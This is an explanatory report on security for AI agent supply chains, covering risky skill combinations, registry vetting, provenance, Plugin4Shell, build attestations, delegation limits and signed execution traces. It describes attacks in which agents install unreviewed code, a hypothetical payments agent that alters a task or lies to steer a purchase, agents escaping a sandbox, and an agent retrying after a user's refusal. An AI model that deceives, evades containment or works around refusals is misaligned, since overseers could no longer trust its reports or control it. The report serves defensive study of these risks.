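Vetting usually examines one component at a time, but an agent can combine all the components installed on it. If a research agent has one skill that reads a firm's shared documents and another that sends data to websites, it can send the documents to a website. Neither skill could do that alone, and each might deserve to pass its own review.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often two individually safe skills are dangerous together. They checked 1,520 ClawHub skills for eight abilities, such as reading files and sending data out, and defined ten combinations of abilities as dangerous. By this standard, 651 skills were safe individually, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills had a dangerous combination. The definition is broad, since more than half of the 1,520 skills counted as dangerous on their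 own.

Most of these warnings were false alarms. A human reviewer, with suggestions from two language models, examined 200 of the flagged combinations in the pairs. After weighting, about 18% were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). Wang and colleagues project that about 4% of all the pairs are risky, though this depends on an assumption about pairs that contain several combinations.

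Even if only 4% of skill pairs are risky, the number of risky pairs rises quickly as an agent gains skills, because the total number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of skills. An agent with 30 skills like those in the study has 435 pairs, of which about 18 would be risky.

Whether a risky pair of skills leads to harm depends heavily on the model. Researchers installed a risky pair and directly asked models to download and run an untrusted program. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the process in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, models complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials. These tests show that some models will obey a harmful request, but they are poor evidence that installing the pair made models more likely to comply.

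*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes three ways that individually safe skills can cause harm when combined. In "capability flow", one skill's output enables another to do harm, as when private documents reach a skill that can send them out. In "trust transfer", an agent treats information as reliable because it came through a trusted skill. In "authorization confusion", permission for one step is treated as permission for another. For example, an employee's approval to compare suppliers might be taken as approval to pay one.

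A registry can't check well for risky combinations of skills because it has no information about which skills each user will use together. The application that runs the agent has that information, and Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a millisecond per installation. The number of warnings is again a problem. A scan in *Scientific Agent Skills* produced 449 warnings about groups of skills, including one that flagged nearly every skill that reads data as possibly part of a chain of leaks.

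### What registries now require

Several registries now vet what they list, but their rules differ widely.

ClawHub remains open to publishers and audits each release automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the audit combines SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own risk analysis. That analysis checks whether a skill's access matches its stated purpose, which should produce fewer false alarms than treating every powerful ability as suspicious. Users see a label such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious". A "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and OpenClaw warns that it isn't a guarantee.

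The MCP Registry, a public list of MCP servers, requires publishers to prove that they control the name they publish under, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. It leaves scanning the servers' code to others. Its *Moderation Policy* says that the maintainers remove malware and spam, but that users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

Anthropic (2026) promises to review the MCP servers, skills and plugins in its own directories, both when developers submit them and afterwards. Developers must keep complying with its policy to stay listed. Anyone submitting a plugin needs a GitHub repository they can edit, which must be public before the listing goes live. Anthropic also checks the names and descriptions of MCP servers' tools.

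Docker (2025) ties each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to one exact version of the source code. It has also introduced automated audits and trust levels for publishers.

These are the registries' own descriptions, so they show what the rules are but not how well anyone enforces them. The invented firm can't assume that all registries offer the same assurance. A listing in the MCP Registry mainly shows that the publisher controls a name, while one in Anthropic's directories should mean that Anthropic has examined the product.

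Many components get little human attention even where nearly all are checked automatically. Xiong and Zhang found that 99.51% of ClawHub's listings had at least one automated review result, but 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment from any user. The number of listings had nearly doubled in 91 days. A team that could review every skill in March would have needed nearly twice as many people to do so by June.

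### Why vetting is still worth doing

Vetting catches crude attacks, and many real attacks, such as the ClawHavoc campaign, are crude. Ji and colleagues still recommend ordinary scanners as a lightweight first filter, but they call this "hygiene" and say it shouldn't be the basis for trusting a skill.

Vetting also makes attackers work harder, though perhaps not by much. AIR says it spent less than an hour preparing its experiment, and The Hacker News reports that real campaigns have used outside pages in the same way for months. But a disguise can attract attention. When Ji and colleagues simply asked a language model whether a skill was malicious, it caught 78.7% of synthetic attacks with one kind of disguise and 55.3% without it. The model also wrongly flagged 38% of harmless skills with the same disguise.

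The strongest argument for a registry that reviews its contents may be that it can withdraw a component that its first check missed. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that anyone signed in to ClawHub can report a listing, and that staff can hide, quarantine or revoke it, ban the publisher and cancel the account's access tokens. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can apply penalties automatically after a warning, which should help against bulk uploaders. It can restore a listing flagged by mistake.

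Such a recall would have stopped new installations of AIR's skill soon after someone noticed the changed page. It would not have removed the copies already on users' computers, just as deleting postmark-mcp from npm left installed copies in place. To act on a recall, the firm needs its own record of the components and versions it has installed and the agents that use them.

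## What do provenance checks prove about a component?

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a component came from and what people did to it. A provenance check establishes who approved a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. Unlike a scanner, it doesn't look for signs of harm. Nobody has to understand the contents, so the check works equally well on a short text file and on a model with billions of unreadable numbers, but a harmful component can also pass every check.

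### One check from start to finish

Suppose the author of the invented firm's price-comparison skill releases version 1.4 with a full set of safeguards.

| Step | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The author packs the files and computes their hash | Any copy with the same hash has the same contents | Who made the files, or whether they are safe |
| The author signs the hash with a private key | Someone who holds that key approved exactly these files | That nobody has stolen the key, or that the author means well |
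| The registry records the hash and the signature | The registry listed this version under this name | That anyone at the registry read the files |
| The firm's installer recomputes the hash and checks the signature | The firm received the files that the key holder approved | That the key belongs to the person the firm has in mind |
| The installer pins version 1.4 | Later installations should use the same files | That those files will always do the same thing |

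If f is the set of files that arrived, h the pinned hash, s the signature and k the public key that goes with the author's private one, the installer should accept the skill only if all three of these hold:

- H(f) = h
- Verify(k, h, s) = true
- k belongs to the publisher that the firm meant to trust

Software can check the first two conditions in moments, but the third depends on someone having told the installer which key to expect. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed his package with his own key and met the first two conditions honestly, because the files were his. Only a customer who knew that Postmark signs with a different key would have noticed a problem.

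Authors also lose keys or leave them where others can copy them. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. The author logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub or email, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, valid for only minutes. It then records the signature in a public log. Someone who takes over the account can still sign as the author, but the real author can find the forged entry if they check the log.

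Pinning also keeps out fixes. If the author fixes a version 1.4 flaw in version 1.5, a firm pinned to 1.4 still has the flaw. The firm therefore has to update the pin now and then, and each update means trusting a new set of files.

### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents can install plugins, which are packages that can bundle skills with MCP server settings. A plugin marketplace can list the address of a plugin's code repository and pin one commit, a snapshot of the code identified by a 40-character hash. In September 2026, AIR, the security firm that ran the brand-landingpage experiment, disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit but did not check that they had received it.

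The flaw comes from how Git, the program that manages these repositories, looks up names. A repository's owner can give a branch, which is a movable label for a line of work, almost any name, including a string identical to a commit's hash. When a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git uses the branch (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). The owner could therefore point such a branch at unreviewed code, and the agent would install that code and report a clean installation at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a different version of the same problem.

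The hash was correct, but the agents used it only to look up the commit and didn't check the download against it. The fix is to compare the commit on disk with the pinned one after the download, and stop if they differ.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything once the plugin is installed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moved a pin to a newly reviewed version, the agent repeated the faulty download, so the attacker's code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before.

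The attacker still had to control the plugin's repository, either by writing the plugin or by taking over somebody else's. AIR says takeovers are common, and reports 925 hijacked skills that reached 134,000 agents. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so plugins hosted there were safe from this trick for three of the four agents. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow such names. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents" presumably counts everyone who ran an affected product, and fewer must have had a vulnerable plugin. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says the flaw didn't affect.

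None of this excuses the missing check, and the four vendors handled it very differently. AIR found the flaw in May and told them in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, dated 16 June | Nine release notes, none of which mentions the flaw |
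| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Documentation that describes pinned plugins as immune to branch changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | A move of consumer users to Google's newer Antigravity CLI |

GitHub says in its defence that its platform blocks the deceptive names. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. The researchers have the stronger argument, because a rule on GitHub's servers can't protect users who download a plugin from Bitbucket.

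A marketplace can't close the gap either, because the agent looks up the pin on the user's machine. The marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that wouldn't help with Gemini CLI.

As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that public catalogues use for known vulnerabilities. Many companies find out what to patch by checking their software against those catalogues. A company that relied on this method, or on Claude Code's release notes, could easily have stayed on an old version.

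### Recording how something was built

A *build attestation* is a signed statement of which source code went into a build, which instructions ran and which service ran them. A signature on the finished files doesn't provide this information, as the SolarWinds attack showed. In-toto is a common format for attestations, and it ties each claim to the hash of the finished file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that sets levels of assurance for them.

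At SLSA's Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the provenance record. This helps against lookalike packages, because an impostor can't produce an authenticated record of a build from a repository they don't control. A customer who insisted on packages built from Postmark's own repository would have rejected postmark-mcp. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that none can tamper with another or access the key that signs the provenance records.

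An attack on TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026 shows why the difference matters. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker proposed a code change from outside the project, and a badly configured workflow ran that code with the project's own privileges. The code poisoned a cache of stored packages that the official release process later reused. When the release ran, the attacker's code read a login token from the machine's memory and used it to publish malicious packages.

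The result was 84 malicious releases across 42 packages, all with valid attestations. The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and build service. They were entirely accurate because the attacker had got inside the build itself rather than forging its record.

The malware then spread itself to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that these later packages also carried attestations that appeared valid. According to Snyk, an earlier wave in April had used a settings file for the coding agent Claude Code to stay on infected machines.

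Snyk describes the May packages as carrying valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA's maintainers dispute this because npm's built-in system reaches only Level 2, and Level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the exposed token. They have an interest in defending their standard, but its requirements are public and their argument seems right. If a security company and the maintainers can't agree on a package's level, an ordinary buyer who sees "valid attestation" has little chance of knowing it.

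Even Level 3 shows only that the service faithfully turned the source into a package, and the source may still be malicious. A newer part of the standard, the Source Track, records how code was approved, including whether someone reviewed it and which accounts took part. Those records would have been more relevant to XZ Utils, where the attacker was a trusted contributor.

A stricter rule about who may build TanStack's packages wouldn't have helped, because the expected service built them. But both release runs that published malware ended in failure, and according to SLSA, a simple alert for packages published from failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes.

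### Thompson's compiler

Attestations shift trust from the author to the tools that built the component. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson argued that inspecting source code can't show whether those tools are trustworthy.

His example was a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into something a computer can run. Thompson described changing a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one that recognised when the compiler was compiling a new copy of itself and inserted both changes into the copy. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source, and the resulting compiler would still insert them into every new compiler it built from the clean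 source.

The main practical response is the *reproducible build*. Developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, so that the same source always produces the same file. Independent people can then build the source on their own machines and compare hashes. If SolarWinds had worked this way, a second build from its clean source would have produced a different file from the one it shipped. TanStack's poisoned cache existed only in TanStack's build environment, so someone rebuilding elsewhere wouldn't have used it.

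This doesn't fully answer Thompson, since everyone might use the same infected compiler and get the same infected result. David A. Wheeler developed a test for that case, called diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T an unrelated compiler. Write A(s) for the program that A produces from s. The tester first builds T(s), a fresh copy of the suspect compiler, and then uses that copy to compile s again. The test compares:

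(T(s))(s) with A(s)

T and A may generate different code, so T(s) may not match A(s). But if neither compiler has been tampered with, T(s) and A behave the same way, so they should produce identical output from the same source. If the outputs match, Thompson's attack could only be present if T contained the same hidden changes, which is unlikely if different people wrote T.

A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source and judge whether it is safe. For a skill, that review is nearly the whole problem, because the text is both the source and the finished product. AIR's brand-landingpage skill would have passed any such test, since its files never changed.

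### Can anyone reproduce a model?

A model usually comes as a folder of large files. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, using Sigstore or an ordinary key. If the invented firm checked such a signature on its coding agent's model, it would know that nobody had swapped the weights since the third party signed them, but not what the third party had trained the model to do.

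Confirming that a model's weights came from the stated data would require repeating the training, which is much harder than repeating a software build. Large runs cost too much to repeat, and developers rarely share all their data. A repeated run may also produce different weights, because computers round decimal numbers and the order of addition can change the result. For example, in standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly larger result than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Graphics processors split sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips add the parts in different orders. Over many training steps, these differences can grow until two faithful runs of the same training produce different weights and therefore different hashes.

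Researchers have shown at small scale that an auditor can repeat a training run on a different type of chip and reproduce the weights exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer compute at higher precision than necessary, round the results and record which way it rounded the close cases, so that the auditor could round them the same way. The largest model they tested had 117 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run agents have.

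A trainer can also provide a cryptographic proof that it followed the stated procedure, and an auditor can check the proof without seeing the data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, and training takes many thousands of steps.

A developer can already sign a statement of the starting model, the hashes of the datasets, the code and the settings. This statement resembles a build attestation, and it is reliable only if whoever controls the training machines is honest. Some processors can also sign a measurement of the software they have loaded, which makes it harder to lie about the training program.

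Even perfect reproduction wouldn't remove a backdoor that came from the data. Rerunning Boisvert and colleagues' training with the same poisoned examples would produce the same compromised agent. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoor is hidden in numbers that are supposed to be random, so an auditor who reused the recorded numbers would reproduce the backdoor exactly and declare the model genuine. To prevent this, the auditor would have to choose the random numbers.

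Reproduction makes investigation easier. If a developer discovers that a data supplier was malicious, they can use a reliable record of which datasets went into which models to find the models that need retraining.

### Bills of materials

A *bill of materials* is a list of everything in a product. Software companies have used these lists for years to find which products contain a flawed library. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* provides a bill-of-materials template for agents and a program that checks whether a list follows it.

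Combined with signatures and attestations, such a list could record a good deal about each kind of component:

| Component | What the record could contain | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the weight files; the model it started from; training data and code; the signer | Behaviour learned from poisoned data; for a hosted model, which weights the provider is really running |
| Dataset | Hashes; sources and collection dates; filters applied; licence | Whether any of the samples are poisoned |
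| Skill | A hash of every file; the author and repository; the tools it needs | What an agent will do after reading the text; the contents of linked pages |
| MCP server installed locally | The package's hash, source, builder and dependencies | Anything it downloads while running |
| Remote MCP server | Its address and operator; the tool descriptions at the time of approval | The code behind the address; its answers to the agent |

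Skills and remote servers are the weakest entries in this table and the components most specific to agents. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin can pin a remote server's address, but whoever runs the server can change its responses without a commit or a review. Red Hat also calls the plain-text instructions in a skill the one part of a plugin with no automated defence. Even if a hash shows that those instructions haven't changed since the review, an agent may interpret them differently from the reviewer.

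Operators can narrow the gap for remote servers by having the application that runs the agent hash each tool's description when a person approves it, and ask for approval again if the description changes. This would probably have exposed the Deadbugz server when its descriptions changed. It wouldn't help against malicious text in a tool's results, because results are supposed to change with every call.

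A bill of materials also has to describe what is installed. If the invented firm had compiled its list from plugin pins while running a vulnerable version of Codex, the list could have shown the reviewed commit even though different code was installed. The firm should compute the hashes from the installed files.

It should also keep its copy somewhere the supplier can't reach. Pillar Security describes an attack in which an intruder with a stolen token deleted 97 releases of a popular open-source project, along with their checksums and bills of materials. Customers who relied on the project's own page to check what they had installed would have had nothing to check it against. The intruder also published a malicious editor extension designed to make local coding agents gather sensitive information. The whole break-in took less than 45 minutes.

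The payments vendor could provide a list of its models, tools and subcontractors, but the firm can't check it by hashing files on the vendor's servers. The list would be a signed statement, useful mainly if a contract gave the firm a remedy when it turned out to be false.

### Signed agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol lets a provider sign the card that describes its agent, but doesn't require a signature. A coordinator can verify the signature to confirm that the holder of a certain key approved the card, and that nobody has since changed the address or list of abilities on it.

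If the coordinator downloads the card directly from the payments vendor's website, the signature adds little, because the encrypted connection already shows which domain supplied the file. The signature matters more when the card comes from a registry that collects cards from many vendors. Without it, a dishonest registry could change the address in the card and send the firm's invoices to a different agent.

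The coordinator also needs a trusted source for the key that verifies a signed card. The card can include a link to the key, so an attacker who writes a false card can link to their own key. The signature would then be valid but wouldn't prove that the card is genuine. A coordinator should accept only keys that it obtained independently, or keys published on a domain that the firm already trusts.

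A card identifies a provider and an address, but it contains nothing verifiable about the agent that answers there. The vendor could replace the model, rewrite the role instructions or hire a new subcontractor without changing the card. Nor does the signature show that the agent has the abilities listed on the card, because a malicious vendor can validly sign a false description in its own name. The firm can still hold the vendor accountable for the card, since the vendor can't easily deny having published it. To have a record of what the agent later did, the firm would also need signed logs of its actions.

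### Adoption and legal duties

Many of these tools are available, but few people are required to use them. On 6 August 2026, several large companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills and MCP settings so that the same plugin works in different agents. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) lists AWS, Cursor's maker Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel among the publishers, with Google as a core maintainer. Version 1.0 deliberately leaves publisher identity, provenance and signatures to each application (Kirschner, *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, 2026), although the format would have been a convenient place to require signatures.

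That made the standard easier to agree on. It also means that a plugin can now move between agents more easily than proof of its origin can, and that each agent's developers must write their own checks. Plugin4Shell is a reason to doubt that all of those checks will be correct.

Research offers limited guidance on how much these checks would help. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Only 278 of these cases (42%) included a direct assessment of whether the safeguard worked, and strong protection was uncommon. The count covers every kind of safeguard, from signing to sandboxes, so it doesn't show that provenance checks do worse than others.

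The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, imposes the strongest legal duty. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also exercise due diligence over third-party components and draw up a machine-readable bill of materials covering at least the product's top-level dependencies. They don't have to publish it.

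The Act leaves out much of the invented firm's system. Its main duties don't apply to a volunteer who gives away a skill, because the volunteer isn't selling a product. It covers remote services mainly where they form part of a product that the manufacturer sells, so the payments agent may fall outside it if the vendor offers it only as an online service. The Act will probably do more to secure the ordinary software an agent runs on than the instructions and services that steer it.

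The United States relies more on guidance. In August 2025, its cybersecurity agency, CISA, proposed updated minimum contents for software bills of materials, including a hash for each component. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a rule that had required federal agencies to collect security attestations from software suppliers, and left each agency to decide what to ask for. The G7's cybersecurity working group has set out a shared, non-binding vision for AI bills of materials, which would also cover models and datasets.

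Work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, published a concept paper on how organisations could build on existing login and authorisation standards to identify agents and control what they may do. NIST asked for comments and set no requirements. For now, a firm that wants a signed agent card, a bill of materials or notice before a model changes will usually have to negotiate it into the contract.

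## What limits the damage after a bad component gets in?

The invented firm may never persuade its payments vendor to announce model changes in advance, but it can decide what the vendor's agent has access to. It can do the same for any component that passed vetting and carries a valid signature. This approach, called containment, assumes that some component will turn out to be bad and limits what that component can do.

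The basic rule for limiting damage is that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle, called *least privilege*, in 1975. Many agents start with more access than that. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream systems authorise an agent once per session and give it every tool that the connected servers offer, whether or not the task needs it.

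### Limits for the four agents

The firm could restrict its agents like this:

| Agent | Limit | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Passes on only a supplier's name, price and contract length | Remarks that don't fit the form, such as a warning about poor support |
| Research agent | Reads only the folder of hosting contracts and can't upload files | Useful information stored in other folders |
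| Coding agent | Works on a copy of the billing script, without the payment key | Automatic tests against the live payment service |
| Payments agent | Gets permission to pay one invoice, which expires after an hour | Payments that run late, or at night when nobody can renew the permission |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that, besides choosing an agent's tools, a system can limit when the agent uses a tool, what values it enters, how much data comes back and what it passes to a subagent. For the payments agent, limits on the values matter most, because an honest payment and a theft use the same tool.

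In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five existing defences against this. In one task, an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The team also tested each defence on calls that the agent had not made, such as setting the rent to 12,000 or to zero. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5 making the decisions, two defences allowed the correct amount and all three wrong ones. A third blocked all four, which would have left the rent at 1,100. A fourth allowed the correct amount and blocked all three wrong ones. The fifth, Claude Code's auto mode, allowed the correct amount and blocked two wrong ones, but it was not tested on the last because the agent never issued that call.

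The researchers built 10,471 such tests from 97 tasks and scored each defence by its leakage:

leakage = (weight of the unneeded calls it allows) / (weight of all unneeded calls)

A harmless read has a weight of 1, while an irreversible action that affects money or another party has a weight of 27. If a defence blocks nine harmless reads but allows one transfer to a stranger, its leakage is 27/36, or 75%, even though it blocked nine of the ten calls.

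Tighter limits don't always make an agent less useful. Two defences had almost the same leakage, but agents' task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher under the slightly tighter one. The firm therefore has to test a limit on its own tasks to learn how it affects task completion.

### Passing on less authority, never more

Limits on single agents don't help much if one agent can borrow another's access. To prevent this, an agent that delegates a task should pass on some or all of its own authority, but never more. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) writes the rule for a parent p and a child c as:

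Cap(c) ⊆ Cap(p)

If every delegation follows this rule, authority can't grow along the chain, so the research agent can't get the coding agent to run a command for it.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, enforce the rule with macaroons, a type of access token that any holder can restrict further. Suppose the firm's login server issues a token for task 417. The coordinator limits it to the hosting folder and then to reading:

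- s₀ = HMAC(secret, "task 417, expires 11:00")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "hosting folder only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

HMAC combines a key and a text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The research agent receives the three texts and s₂, so it can add another restriction by computing s₃ from s₂. To remove "read only", it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. When the agent opens a document, the login server recomputes the chain from the secret and rejects the token if the codes don't match.

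Because agents can narrow a macaroon themselves, delegation was 30 times faster than with OAuth token exchange, which contacts a central server at every step. But something still has to decide which permissions each task needs, and Veski and colleagues use a small language model to choose them based on the user's request. It found the complete set about 90% of the time, so roughly one request in ten would presumably lack some access it needed. They also assume that the agents' code isn't malicious. The macaroon's codes would still stop a malicious agent from widening a token, but they don't force it to narrow the token before passing it on.

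The expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. In the Drift breach, the attacker exported Cloudflare's tickets five days after first logging in. A one-hour token would have expired long before then, although an attacker inside the vendor's servers might have been able to renew it. Tallam counts a permission as part of an agent's effective authority only until it expires.

Even an hour can be too long, because if the coordinator starts behaving strangely at 10:10, the research agent's token stays valid until 11:00. *AgentCap* (2026) checks every link in the chain for revocation each time an agent uses a token, so cancelling the coordinator's token also disables those derived from it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that systems should also specify whether a warning about one agent restricts the agents below it before anyone revokes a credential.

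Narrowing has two other gaps. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that two subagents can hold the same narrow permission when only one of them should use it. If the payments agent has $500 left and gives two subagents permission to spend up to $500 each, both tokens are valid and together they allow $1,000. The bank or another central record has to keep the balance. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) adds that a token limits what a subagent can fetch, but not what its parent tells it. The coordinator could paste a confidential contract into a message to an agent that isn't allowed to open the contract.

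### What a sandbox contains

The firm could run its coding agent in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the billing script and a fixed set of packages. A malicious package could then damage the copy, but it couldn't read the employee's passwords or contact an attacker's server.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If the billing script needs a new package, the coding agent has to wait for someone to add it. The firm could let the agent download packages itself, but every connection the sandbox allows needs protection too. OpenAI's agents escaped through the package service their sandbox allowed them to use.

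The firm also wants to take the finished script out of the sandbox. If the coding agent hides a backdoor in the script and the firm installs it on the live server, the sandbox hasn't contained the attack, so someone has to examine the script before it goes live.

### Asking a person

The firm can require an employee to approve irreversible actions, such as paying a new supplier. This works only if the employee pays attention, and some evidence suggests that people often don't.

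In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), researchers replaced one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to review commands, blocked 89% of the same commands.

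The experiment favours Anthropic's product in some ways. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this test. But the company reports that real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people may judge a whole plan more carefully than a stream of single commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

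People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where those who approved actions as they came up allowed 40.3% of the ones that exceeded the agent's task. Each participant saw seven such actions, which may have kept them alert. In the study's initial sample, participants who wrote their own policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action.

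Poor approval prompts explain some of the mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

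*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that approval prompts show whether the user can undo an action. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. A refusal therefore needs a technical limit to enforce it. The firm's payments prompt should show the supplier's name, the amount, and the fact that the firm has never paid this supplier before. It should also appear rarely, because an employee who has already approved 50 routine prompts that day may approve this one too.

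### A signed record of every handover

These limits reduce what a bad agent can do, but they don't identify which agent is bad. A payments agent that lies about a price may stay within its permissions and get an honest agent to deliver the false answer. Laws and colleagues designed a signed execution trace to show what each agent told the others.

Suppose the firm's agents again work without a coordinator, and an employee asks which of three hosting suppliers is cheapest. The table shows an honest trace, with message 0 from the employee and one message for each agent's step. Each message has ten fields. Real hashes are much longer than the four-character ones shown here.

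| Field | Message 0 | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | 417 | 417 | 417 | 417 |
| Timestamp | 10:00 | 10:02 | 10:03 | 10:05 |
| Step number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deadline | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Sender | Employee | Research agent | Payments agent | Coding agent |
| Receiver | Research agent | Payments agent | Coding agent | Employee |
| Result of this step | None | Quotes: A $9,000, B $11,000, C $14,000 | Fees are equal | The script runs on A; A is cheapest |
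| Remaining work | Find the cheapest supplier | Check the fees | Check the script and answer | None |
| Allowed agents | All three | All three | All three | All three |
| Hash of the previous message | None | a41c | 7e02 | c95d |

Each sender computes the hash of its whole message and signs it with a private key:

σᵢ = Sign(private key of sender i, H(mᵢ))

The sender then adds the message and signature to the trace and passes on the whole trace. Each message after the first contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an early message breaks the chain.

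Before accepting a task, the receiving agent makes five checks:

1. The sender's signature is valid. In the stricter mode, which the researchers recommend, the agent checks every signature and hash in the trace.
2. The sender and receiver match the names in the message, and both are allowed agents.
3. The user's signature on message 0 is valid, and nobody has changed the task identifier, deadline or list of allowed agents.
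4. The deadline hasn't passed, the timestamp is plausible and the step number matches the message's place in the trace.
5. The agent hasn't already accepted this step of this task, so nobody is replaying an old message.

After the task, an auditor can make six checks on the complete trace:

1. Every signature is valid.
2. Every message contains the correct hash of the one before it.
3. The task identifier, deadline and list of allowed agents never change, and every participant is on the list.
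4. The receiver of each message is the sender of the next, and the step numbers run from 0 without gaps.
5. The timestamps never go backwards, apart from small clock differences, and every step met the deadline.
6. The last message went to the user and contains a result.

The cryptographic work takes milliseconds, while the language models take tens of seconds or more per task, so signing costs almost nothing in speed.

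### An altered task and a signed lie

Suppose the payments agent is trying to get the firm to choose supplier C. It sends the coding agent a copy of the trace with the employee's request changed from "Find the cheapest supplier" to "Find the supplier with the best support".

The hash of message 0 is now 58f0 instead of a41c. The employee signed a41c, so the signature check fails. Message 1 still contains a41c, so the chain is also broken. The payments agent can't repair either problem without the employee's or the research agent's private key. The coding agent rejects the task before doing any work.

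The auditor still can't be sure who changed the request, because the coding agent could have received a correct trace, altered it and accused the payments agent. The auditor therefore names both as suspects. Over many tasks, the agent that keeps appearing in these disputes becomes the more likely culprit.

A cleverer payments agent would leave the earlier messages alone and lie in its own. In message 2, it falsely writes that a discount brings supplier C's price down to $8,500, asks the coding agent to recommend C if the script runs there, and signs the message. The coding agent recommends C. The trace passes all six of the auditor's cryptographic checks because every signature is valid, every hash matches and every agent was allowed to take part. The payments agent's signature proves only that it made the claim about the discount.

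To catch this, the auditor gives a language model a summary of the trace. For each step, the summary shows the task the agent received, the work it chose to do, its result and the work it passed on. It also gives the number of handovers and the total time. The model might flag the payments agent because the research agent quoted $14,000 for C and the discount first appears in the payments agent's message.

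But the discount could be real. The model can't determine this from the trace, so someone would have to ask supplier C. The trace also records what agents report and delegate, not every tool they use. If the research agent secretly uploaded a contract while collecting quotes, its signed message could still look normal.

### Testing the 98% result

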